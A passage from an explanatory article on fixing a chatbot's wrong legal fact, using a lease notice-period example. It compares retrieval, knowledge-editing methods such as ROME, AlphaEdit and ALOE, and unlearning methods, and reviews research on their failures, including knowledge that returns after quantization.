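| The model misread the passage | No | Clearer text, a different model or a check of each claim |
| The weights overrode the page | No, the page was already there | An explicit instruction, then repeated re-tests |
| The question assumed a rule that doesn't exist | Only if a page addresses the assumption | A page written for that misunderstanding |

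Several of these repairs can be made by ordinary editing. A town could write a short page that gives the 60-day rule, its exception and its starting date in the words tenants use. This would help with the search, the chunks and the misreading. It seems a better first step than a new model, although none of these experiments tested it.

Retrieval also adds errors that the model would not have made alone. A model that would have answered correctly from its weights can instead repeat an error from a retrieved page, as happened 31% to 63% of the time in *ClashEval*. The system can also combine passages about different subjects, as Google's overview did with the Munich publisher and another company. The log at least records which passages were involved.

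After a successful repair, the chatbot can still answer "30 days" from its weights if a tenant words the question so oddly that the search misses the ordinance.

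## Experiments on editing: changing one fact in the weights

In knowledge editing, a developer tries to correct this leftover "30" by changing a small part of the model's weights, so that the model answers "60 days" whether or not a search finds the ordinance. The edit requires no extra text in the model's input, and most methods don't slow the model's answers. Researchers have proposed editing methods since about 2020. Success rates were close to 100% in many early tests, but much lower in later tests that were closer to ordinary use.

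### ROME: one new entry in a matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Newer methods have surpassed it, but many still use the same idea.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, one part moves information between tokens and another part, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. ROME changes a single matrix in one of these blocks, in four steps:

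1. **Choose a layer.** The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject, "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one original activation at a time. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the expected answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of them.
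2. **Compute the key.** The key k\* is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads that last token. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the subject.
3. **Compute the value.** ROME searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It also tries to keep the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" the same, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
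4. **Write the pair into the matrix.** After the edit, the key k\* produces the value v\*.

ROME uses the same layer for every edit to a given model instead of searching for each fact separately. In the open model GPT-J, for example, it edits layer 6, which researchers chose from averaged traces (*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)).

The last step treats the matrix W as a store that returns the value Wk for any key k. ROME replaces W with

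Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the output the developer wants minus the current output. C describes which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. This product has rank one, the lowest rank a change can have, which gives the method its name.

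In a small example, W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The developer wants the key (1, 0) to return (1, 1). The gap is (0, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1), and (0, 1) still returns itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0.6, 1.4) instead of itself, because it points partly in the same direction as the edited key and so receives 60% of the change. If (1, 0) stood for the town in the lease example and (0.6, 0.8) for the next town, the edit would have altered the next town's rule as well.

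C can reduce this spillover. An identity matrix means that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only keys and are equally common. If (0.6, 0.8) also appears, nine times as often as either of them, C has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the same formula gives the results in the fourth column below.

| Key | Before the edit | ROME, C is the identity | ROME, (0.6, 0.8) is common | Null-space edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
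|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.36) | (0, 0.25) |

This edit barely affects the common key, but it considerably changes (0, 1), which the first edit left alone. The formula protects common keys by letting rare ones change more. That's sensible on average, but it may not help small towns, which rarely appear in Wikipedia.

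AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and allows only changes that lie in the null space of a set of protected keys, which means they have no effect on the outputs for those keys. The last column of the table shows that when (0.6, 0.8) is protected, its output stays exactly the same and the output for the unprotected key changes even more. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for harmless changes. However, the null space that AlphaEdit constructs is only approximate, so some of the change still affects knowledge it is meant to protect.

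### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four tests, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Three of them match what a full correction of the lease error has to achieve. The score on each test is the share of questions that the edited model answers as it should.

| Test | Name in the research | Question in the lease example | Answer after a good edit |
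|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Reliability or efficacy | "What is the notice period for ending a lease?" | 60 days |
| Rephrasing | Generalization | "How much warning do I owe my landlord?" | 60 days |
| Consequences | Portability | "I gave notice on 1 March. When does my lease end?" | 30 April |
| Locality | Locality or specificity | "What is the notice period in the next town?" | The same as before the edit |

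Locality is defined by comparing the edited model with the original model, not with the truth. If the original model was wrong about the next town, a perfectly local edit would preserve that error.

### Why a legal rule is a poor fit

Most methods take a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle", and replace the object. For the lease, the object would change from "30 days" to "60 days", but it's harder to say what the subject is.

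ROME computes its key from the subject's name. If the developer chooses the town's name as the subject, the matrix returns the new value whenever the model reads that name, even in a question about parking permits. If the developer chooses "notice period", the edit could affect every town. A tenant who types "Can I be out in a month?" mentions neither, so the edit may have no effect.

The rule also has conditions, such as the exception for furnished rooms and perhaps a starting date, so "The town's notice period is 60 days" is false for some tenants. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that many facts are too complicated to state unambiguously as one prompt and one answer. An edit also normally leaves out the source of the new fact and the evidence for it. For a legal rule, these include the ordinance and its date, which a reader needs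 to check the answer.

A developer could turn the rule into several questions and answers, one for each condition. Ren and colleagues tried something similar with events, describing each with several question-and-answer pairs. Most methods did poorly even when they edited in a single event, and AlphaEdit did much worse than it had on simple facts. Events are probably the closest comparison to a statute among these experiments, since the others mostly used short facts about people, places and works.

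### How test design inflated success

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering tests. They asked a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights these questions, edited in the correct answer wherever the model was wrong, and asked again. Each edit started from the original model, so the edits could not interfere with one another. The edited model answered correctly 38.5% of the time, averaged over six editing methods, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

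Harder questions explain little of this gap. When the researchers scored edits on the same questions in the usual way, they also got about 96%. The usual test had four features that made it too easy:

- It repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, with no instructions or other text around it.
- It corrects the model while it answers. After each token, the test program inserts the correct token before asking for the next one, a technique called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "60 days from the end of the month" and the model begins with "30", the program inserts "60" and gives credit for the rest.
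- It stops the answer at the length of the correct one, so it misses anything false that the model would have added.
- It gives partial credit for each matching token.

Yang and colleagues removed these advantages from tests of an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, using 3,000 of the questions. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in a separate memory.

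| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model grades the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The last change had the largest effect. One edited model gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, April 1st, but then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". A tenant who read "60 days" followed by an invented exception would be no better off than before the edit.

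The 38.5% average understates how well the better methods did, because it includes GRACE, another method with a separate memory, which succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Fine-tuning reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%. A developer correcting one error can also check the result, undo a failed edit and try another method. But the developer can check only the questions they think of, so the remaining tests matter.

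### The right words without the meaning

A tenant may also ask "Is 30 days' notice enough?", and the edited model should then answer no. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether edits carry over to negated sentences and true-or-false questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They used nine recent methods and two models, and made 2,000 edits from each of four collections of facts, in batches of 100.

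In one example, the edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model then completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Across the collection this example came from, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the plain prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. When the researchers instead edited the model with the negated sentence ("is not English"), it still gave "English", or the corresponding answer in other examples, on 83.0% of the plain prompts.

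In the true-or-false test, the model read the complete edited statement and judged whether it was true. Qwen 2.5, edited with MEMIT, a method that extends ROME to many facts at once, completed 93.4% of the sentences in that collection with the new answer. It judged only 37.3% of the same statements to be true. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model apparently still leaned toward what it had learned in training.

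Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit may link the subject to the new answer without changing what the model treats as true. In the lease example, the model might produce "60 days" whenever the town and notice periods come up, including in the sentence "you do not need to give 60 days".

Their claim that all nine methods collapsed on all four collections overstates how uniform the results were. In one collection, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts. Small models also handle negation badly without editing, which could explain some of the failures elsewhere.

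Many of these edits also replaced a true fact with a false one, which may have conflicted with the rest of the model's knowledge, so a true correction might work better. But Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting a mistake. It therefore isn't clear whether tests with false edits understate or overstate how well the methods would correct errors.

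### What else should change?

The test of consequences assumes that someone knows what follows from the new fact. For the tenant who gave notice on 1 March, anyone with a calendar can work out when the notice ends. But the sentence "the notice period is 60 days" doesn't determine whether the landlord's notice period also rises to 60 days, or whether a tenant who leaves early now owes two months' rent instead of one. The ordinance might, but the edit doesn't include the ordinance.

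Hase and colleagues connect this problem to belief revision, a branch of philosophy that asks how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. In one of their examples, a person learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the world as we know it, but haven't agreed on how to measure similarity. The right answer also depends on what else the person believes, which developers seldom know about a model. It is also debatable whether a model has beliefs of its own or imitates those of many different writers.

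No editing method, however precise, can derive the rest of a changed law from one new number. But the missing information may exist in the text of the law, and a developer could still edit in the most important consequences one by one.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the correct consequences of each edit were known, so that they could measure failures. They took 100,000 facts from the database Wikidata and linked some of them, so that a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world. A separate statistical program calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit.

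The edited model always stated the new fact correctly. When the new fact implied a different answer to a linked question, such as one about the person's occupation, the model gave that answer only 1% of the time. It didn't even reliably accept the new fact when the same sentence ended in "is true". Its answers about other people hardly changed.

The 1% probably overstates the problem. The model was tiny, and even before the edits it had not learned how words such as "not" and "or" work. The ideal reasoner inferred a person's occupation only from where they had studied, even if the training text stated the occupation directly. Few people would conclude that a film producer is a politician because they learned that she went to a different university. Still, larger models also do badly on the consequences of an edit. In Ren and colleagues' tests of simpler implications, such as reversed relations,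 an 8-billion-weight model scored between 3% and 18% after a single edit to its weights, depending on the method.

### Whether the other answers stay the same

An edit can pass all the tests on its own subject and still damage the rest of the model. Researchers usually check for this by asking locality questions, which are unrelated to the edit, and comparing the answers with a list of correct ones. In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues, largely the same group that had tested negation, put 2,000 of the usual questions to an unedited Llama 3 (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*). Only about a third of its answers matched the list. Most of these questions therefore could not detect damage, because an edit can hardly destroy knowledge that the model never had.

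Teacher forcing inflates scores here too. If the test program has already inserted "Massachusetts", the model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama 3 still scored 37.6% this way on the questions it had answered wrongly.

The researchers then weakened MEMIT's protection of other knowledge by a factor of 10,000, which should have done visible harm. On one standard collection, the usual locality score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. But the edited model's most probable next token after an unrelated question was the same as before the edits in 74.1% of cases, down from 95.4% before the protection was weakened.

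This second measure changes the comparison between methods. The table shows results for Llama 3 after researchers made 2,000 edits all at once.

| Method and question set | Usual locality score | Most probable next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 45.3% | 32.6% |

AlphaEdit protects other knowledge about as well as MEMIT by the usual score but, despite its null-space constraint, less well by the newer measure. With either method, the edited model's usual score on ZsRE is higher than the unedited model's 38.6%. The edits can't have taught the model the answers to unrelated questions, so they more likely changed the form of its replies.

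The newer measure also has a weakness, because the first token can change even if the answer stays the same. A model that used to answer "The notice period is 30 days" and now answers "30 days" would count as changed. So the 32.6% doesn't mean that AlphaEdit damaged two-thirds of the model's other knowledge, but it does show that a high score on the older tests is weak evidence that an edit left everything else unchanged.

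### Many edits, one after another

A single edit usually does little damage by the older measures. But a developer who accepted corrections from the public would have to keep editing the model, and the edits would accumulate. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Afterward, fine-tuning succeeded on an average of 40.5% of the questions and the other five methods on about 3%. (The paper gives 9.3% for the others, but that average includes fine-tuning.) ROME, which had corrected more than half of the errors when the edits were made one at a time, succeeded on 0.1%.

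Fine-tuning succeeded at the edits but damaged other knowledge, with a locality score between 0.4% and 20.4%, depending on the model. GRACE had perfect locality but a success rate of only about 2%.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits and tested all the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but dropped sharply as later batches were added, and the later edits were also less successful. In the lease example, the developer's correction might work when first tested but fail a month later because of edits to other facts.

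Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why small changes can do so much harm. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 30 of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the variation in the strongest direction was more than 100 million times that in the weakest. They measure the effect of an edit in direction k by

R = √n |c| / σ

where c is how far the edit moves the activations in that direction, and σ/√n is their typical size there before the edit, calculated from n examples. A shift of 0.01 is 0.1% of a typical size of 10, but it is ten times a typical size of 0.001. If later edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

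The arithmetic doesn't show that these distortions matter, since a direction with almost no signal may carry no useful information. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. In their experiments, larger distortions correlated with lower success for ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Even where the correlation is strong, it could arise because distortion and failure both increase with the number of edits.

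Their experiments are more convincing than the theory. When they edited Llama 3.1 with a long series of facts, most methods dropped to near zero on all four tests. AlphaEdit held up much better, scoring 69.5% on success and 55.5% on rephrasing, but only 8.6% on consequences. The researchers report similar trends whether or not the model had been confident about a fact, so confident errors alone do not explain the decline.

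AlphaEdit's locality score was also low, at 8.4%, but this figure is hard to interpret. In a similar experiment with another model, the unedited model scored only 15.5%. Locality is defined by comparison with the model's answers before editing, so an unedited model should score 100%. The researchers seem to have compared the answers with a reference list instead, the practice the January critique rejects.

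Editing worked less well on the other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. AlphaEdit succeeded on 46% of the facts after the full series, compared with 90% for a simple system that retrieved the new facts as text. The edited model sometimes produced the right next token and then reasoned its way back to the old fact. Most leading chatbots now reason before they answer, so this result is more worrying than its small scale suggests. In the lease example, an edited reasoning model could begin with 60 days, recall that 30 is usual and conclude that the tenant may leave on 31 March.

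A long series of edits can also damage unrelated skills. On mathematics problems, ten edits with ROME lowered this model's accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero. AlphaEdit left accuracy almost unchanged. Ren and colleagues think editing may still work under carefully limited conditions.

### Giving each edit an address

Newer methods try to control when an edit takes effect. In September 2026, Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, divided the task into two parts: what to write, and which inputs should receive it. Their method leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds a separate term:

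output = Wh + U g(h)

Here h is the input to the matrix, and each column of U contains the change for one edit. The function g compares h with a stored "address" for each edit. If the match is too weak, g is exactly zero and the edit has no effect. Li and colleagues train the addresses on paraphrases, which should activate the edit, and on other questions about the same subject, which should not.

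In the two-number example, the address could be (1, 0) and the threshold 0.8. The key (0.6, 0.8) matches the address at only 0.6, so it keeps its old value and the next town's rule stays the same. But if one tenant's unusual wording produces the key (0.7, 0.71), the match is 0.7, which is also below the threshold, and that tenant still gets "30 days".

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using three collections of 839 to 1,301 edits. The success rate was 95.5% to 99.9% on the original wording but only 21.7% to 47.2% on rephrased questions. Locality was 98.1% to 100%, measured against the model's own previous answers, unlike in many earlier studies. In one edited model that they examined more closely, an edit's gate opened to an average of 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rephrasings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

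AlphaEdit made the opposite trade-off on Llama 3.1. On the CounterFact collection, it answered 81.3% of the rephrased questions correctly but kept only 32.5% of the unrelated answers unchanged. ALOE is good evidence that many edits need not wreck a model. It doesn't remove the conflict between correcting the answer to every wording of a question and leaving answers about the next town unchanged, and the study did not test whether the model also corrected facts that follow from the edited one. Missing more than half of the rephrasings, as ALOE did, is a serious defect in a public chatbot, because few tenants will use the developer's exact words.

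ALOE also makes the model a little more like a database. Each edit has its own address and change, so storage grows with every edit. A developer could perhaps delete an outdated edit by removing its entry, but the method calculates the changes jointly, and Li and colleagues do not report testing such a deletion.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion weights, and none reports an edit to a deployed chatbot. A developer could be correcting facts this way without publishing it. The nearest documented practice is OpenAI's occasional fine-tuning to correct false statements about people, but the company did not describe a method for changing one fact in isolation. A developer who edited a fact in the weights would have to repeat the tests on the public version, because its weights may be stored at lower precision, which can erase small changes. A town that rents its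 model would also have to persuade the developer to change the weights for every customer to correct one local rule.

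## Experiments on unlearning: removing knowledge and suppressing it

Unlike knowledge editing, which aims to make a model state a chosen fact, unlearning uses further training to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that it could not currently reverse a model's training to remove one person's data. Researchers have proposed many approximations that take less computation. These can often stop a model from producing a text, but there is much less evidence that they remove what the model learned from it.

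### A model that never saw the text

Suppose a developer divides the training data into a forget set, such as the old leaflet about leases, and a retain set, which is everything else. The developer could train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning is perfect if nobody could tell the changed model from this retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give a formal version of this standard. Because training involves chance, it compares probabilities instead of two particular sets of weights. One common form, borrowed from privacy research, requires for every possible outcome that

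P(unlearned model) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if the retrained model would answer "30 days" 40% of the time, the unlearned model must give that answer between about 35% and 45% of the time. A model that never gave it would fail the test.

Retraining a large model for every removal request costs too much, so developers need substitutes. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts these by their goal. Some methods are meant to remove the knowledge, which requires changing the weights. Others are meant only to stop the model from outputting the knowledge, which it may still encode. A developer can suppress an answer this way by training the model to reply "I don't know", by redirecting its activations or by blocking certain tokens. Some suppression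 methods leave the weights unchanged. One stores the unwanted text in a retrieval system, which adds an instruction to treat the text as confidential whenever a question matches it.

### Pushing an answer down

Gradient ascent, the simplest removal method, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point. Lowering the probability of "30 days" from 70% to 7% raises its loss, −log p, by 2.3, and lowering it from 7% to 0.7% raises the loss by another 2.3. Because each tenfold reduction raises the loss by the same amount, the method keeps lowering the probability after the answer has become rare, and it keeps changing weights that other answers depend on.

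Developers therefore usually add a second term:

total loss = L_forget + λ · L_retain

For gradient ascent, L_forget is the average log-probability of the forget set, so minimising it makes that text less likely. L_retain is either the ordinary training loss on text the model should still know, or a measure of how far the model's predictions for that text have moved from the original model's. A larger λ protects more of the model's other knowledge but makes forgetting harder.

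Negative preference optimization, or NPO, builds a brake into the forget term. It compares the current probability p of the unwanted text with its probability p₀ before unlearning:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

With β = 1, NPO starts with the same gradient weight as gradient ascent. The weight falls to about 18% of its initial value by the time the probability of "30 days" has dropped from 70% to 7%, and to about 2% when the probability reaches 0.7%.

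The retain term does not always make forgetting more selective. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model with 6 billion weights forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. At the lowest learning rate they used, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 54.0% on the retain set. When they added a retain term that penalized drift, accuracy fell only to 71.0% on the forget set and 58.5% on the retain set. The term reduced the drop on the retain set from 11.5 to 7.0 percentage points, but it also reduced the drop on the forget set by about the same proportion, from 13.5 to 7.9 points.

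### Why forgetting a wrong rule doesn't correct it

If the model invented the notice period, as ChatGPT may have invented Max Schrems's birthday, there is no leaflet to put in the forget set. A developer could collect the model's false answers and train against those, but that would be suppressing them.

Even if the leaflet exists and unlearning works perfectly, the tenant may notice no difference. In the earlier calculation with two weights, removing the leaflet lowered the probability of "30" only from 70% to about 68%, and perfect unlearning would have the same effect.

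The developer could enlarge the forget set to include every page that gives 30 days as a notice period. The set would then also contain the next town's page, which is correct, and whatever those pages explain about deposits and repairs. Putting similar pages in the retain set would protect some of this knowledge, but the two terms of the loss would then push the model in opposite directions on nearly identical sentences.

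Forgetting an answer also leaves open what the model should say instead. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that the usual forget terms specify what should become less likely, "not what the model should do instead". In the lease example, "60" has 25% and "90" has 5%. If "30" vanished and the other two grew in proportion, "60" would rise to 83%, a good result, but only because "60" started out more likely than "90". If those two figures had been reversed, five tenants in six would be told "90 days". The model could also begin to answer unrelated questions badly, and the forget term would still be satisfied as long as "30 days" became rarer.

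Unlearning by itself is a way to stop a model from stating something, but a tenant who asks about a notice period needs the right answer. To supply it, the developer has to train the model on the 60-day ordinance or edit the fact in, and both methods have the problems already described. Unlearning might help by weakening the old answer first.

### Removed or only hidden?

If a model no longer gives an answer, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Testers can check for hidden knowledge by rephrasing the question, asking it in another language or using prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions. They can also train the model a little more and see whether the answer returns.

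Xu and colleagues relied mainly on this last test, training each unlearned model once more on the forget set. For models that had undergone a single unlearning request, this generally brought accuracy back to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%, even where gradient ascent had pushed it down to 58.2%. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The models' internal activations had also barely changed, which supports their view that the knowledge was suppressed.

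But training on the abstracts would also improve a model that had never seen them. Xu and colleagues judged recovery against the original model. A comparison with a model retrained without the abstracts would show how much of the recovery came from old knowledge and how much from new learning.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) partly avoid this problem. They used gradient ascent to make a model with 8 billion weights forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors, which left its accuracy on those questions at 2.8%. They then trained it for 50 steps on 200 unrelated general instructions, and its accuracy rose to 43.6%. The model could not have learned facts about these authors from the new examples, but it may have regained some general ability to write plausible answers, which a retrained model would also have. If the effect holds for deployed models, a developer who had suppressed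 the 30-day rule could bring it back with a routine update that never mentioned leases.

Repeated unlearning requests do more damage to a model, and accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the kind of damage. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for 100 rounds of gradient ascent at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Text | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
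| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Both models seemed ruined after unlearning, but one recovered almost completely and the other never did. Their activations were a better indicator of lasting damage. In the model that didn't recover, they had moved more than ten times as far from their original positions as in the one that did.

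A developer wants the model to lose the forget set permanently and nothing else. Xu and colleagues came nearest to this by changing only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call the loss "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because the extra training did not include the forget set, and training on that set had restored other models fastest. The model's accuracy on the retain set also remained 12 points below its original level.

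### What rounding can undo

Quantization can bring back knowledge in an unlearned model, even if nobody attacks it. Companies often quantize a model, meaning they store its weights at lower precision, to make it cheaper to run. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43, rounding erases the change, because both values round to 0.4. A change of the same size from 0.44 to 0.46 moves the rounded weight from 0.4 to 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between multiples of 0.1, a change of 0.02 alters the rounded weight in one case out of five.

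Real unlearning makes much smaller changes, since large ones would damage other knowledge. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, studied a model with 7 billion weights that had unlearned a set of BBC news articles through gradient ascent with a retain term, and found that the weights had moved by 0.00003 on average. Storing each weight in 4 bits allows only 16 values, which were 0.268 apart, so by the same reasoning about one weight in 9,000 would round to a different value. When Mishra and Mehreen compared the rounded models, between 99.94% and 100% of the weights were identical.

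They then tested what the models could still reproduce. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100. Successful unlearning would give low scores for the forgotten articles and high scores for the retained ones.

| Model | Forgotten articles, continued word for word | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
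| Original, 4 bits | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned, 16 bits | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

Rounding brought back most of the forgotten knowledge, but it also restored knowledge the model was supposed to retain. Before rounding, the unlearned model could answer almost nothing about the articles it was meant to keep, so this was already a poor case of unlearning. Some of the forgetting survived rounding, since complete recovery would have returned the first score to 36.2. This may be because practical 4-bit formats often use a separate grid for each small block of weights, with finer steps than the 0.268 in the calculation.

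The proposed repair adds a penalty whenever the model's score for a possible next token stays within 0.5 of its original score:

penalty = average of max(0, 0.5 − |new score − old score|)

Mishra and Mehreen argue that this forces the weights to move far enough for the change to survive rounding, but their results don't support that. With the repair, the word-for-word score at 4 bits ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 depending on the settings, compared with 24.4 without it. Many tiny weight changes can add up to the same difference in output score, so a different score doesn't guarantee that any particular weight has crossed a rounding boundary.

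QUAIL also includes a test that should be closer to the problem of wrong answers. The model had to forget 1,690 tweets from a collection labelled as factual or misinformation, and lower scores on reproducing them would have indicated forgetting. The original model scored 16.2. The unlearned model scored 17.7 before rounding and 16.7 after it, and the repaired versions scored 17.5 and 16.4. Since no unlearned model scored below the original at either precision, the test gives no reason to think that unlearning had removed the misinformation, and it is little help in judging whether rounding restores it.

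Khan and Sohel found a similar recovery under narrower conditions. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model's own weights stayed fixed, and then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%. With GradDiff, which adds a retain term, it raised accuracy from 0.8% to 15.1%. When they merged the adapter into the model and used standard 4-bit software, the recovery disappeared, and accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. The risk of recovery therefore depends on how a company stores and runs its model.

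The claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless looks doubtful. In the simulated 8-bit test, accuracy was zero for every method, including NPO, which had failed to make the model forget and scored 63.6% before rounding. Harmless rounding would have left that score nearly unchanged. With real 8-bit software, rounding raised accuracy after gradient ascent from 7.0% to 11.0%.

### Methods designed to survive rounding

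Khan and Sohel's repair rounds the weights during training and pushes the unwanted answers down in the rounded model as well:

total loss = −L(θ) − α · L(rounded θ) + λ · L_retain

L is the ordinary loss on the forget set, θ stands for the weights, and α controls how much the rounded version counts. With α = 3, accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed at 4.4% after 4-bit rounding, but accuracy on the retained questions was 4.5%, compared with 52.1% after plain gradient ascent. This is hardly a usable repair, because the model had lost nearly everything and rounding had little left to restore.

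Khan and Sohel conclude that no configuration they tested met three targets at once: forget accuracy of at most 5%, retain accuracy of at least 50%, and forget accuracy of at most 5% after 4-bit rounding. But in their appendix, one of three runs of SalUn, an existing method that changes only selected weights, met all three, at 1.3%, 56.4% and 4.4%. The other two narrowly missed the last target, at 5.5% and 5.6%. The conflict between these targets seems real but less rigid than they suggest, at least for invented authors.

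The best evidence for a repair comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning tends to end at a point where a slight change to the weights undoes it. Their method finds the weights whose changes strongly affect the forget loss but not the retain loss, and rounds them during training so that forgetting has to work despite the rounding. It also updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

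After 4-bit rounding, their method lowered the score on questions about forgotten BBC articles from 50.1 to 28.3 and the score for retained articles from 47.7 to 32.8. Using a penalty for drift as the retain term gave a better balance, with scores falling from 50.9 to 33.0 for the forgotten articles and from 45.8 to 38.9 for the retained ones. Both versions reduced scores more for forgotten articles than for retained ones, which neither of the other repairs achieved convincingly. Word-for-word recall fell less in the first comparison, from 25.0 to 21.1.

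### Where unlearning fits better

Unlearning makes more sense for private records and copyrighted text, because the developer usually knows which document to remove and the model doesn't need a replacement for it. Preventing a long exact copy is also much easier than removing the information in it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, before rounding, NPO with a retain term lowered word-for-word recall of the BBC articles to 0.3, but the model still scored 46.1 on questions about them. That might be enough for a publisher worried about copying, but not for a developer trying to remove a false statement the model learned from those articles.

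Di Gennaro and colleagues' method, MASC, makes the difference clear. At each position in the text, it compares the original next token with the model's most likely alternatives, and it stops training once the original is no longer dominant at enough positions. If the original token has a probability of at most ρ at a share 1 − α of the T positions, the chance of reproducing the whole text is at most

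ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a passage of 100 tokens, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, this is 0.5 to the power 80, or less than one in 10²⁴. For an answer consisting of the single token "30", the same settings allow a probability of 50%. The bound also assumes ordinary sampling. At temperature zero, a token with a probability of 40% still wins if no alternative has more. And it covers only one exact text after one prompt, so it says nothing about "your lease ends on 31 March".

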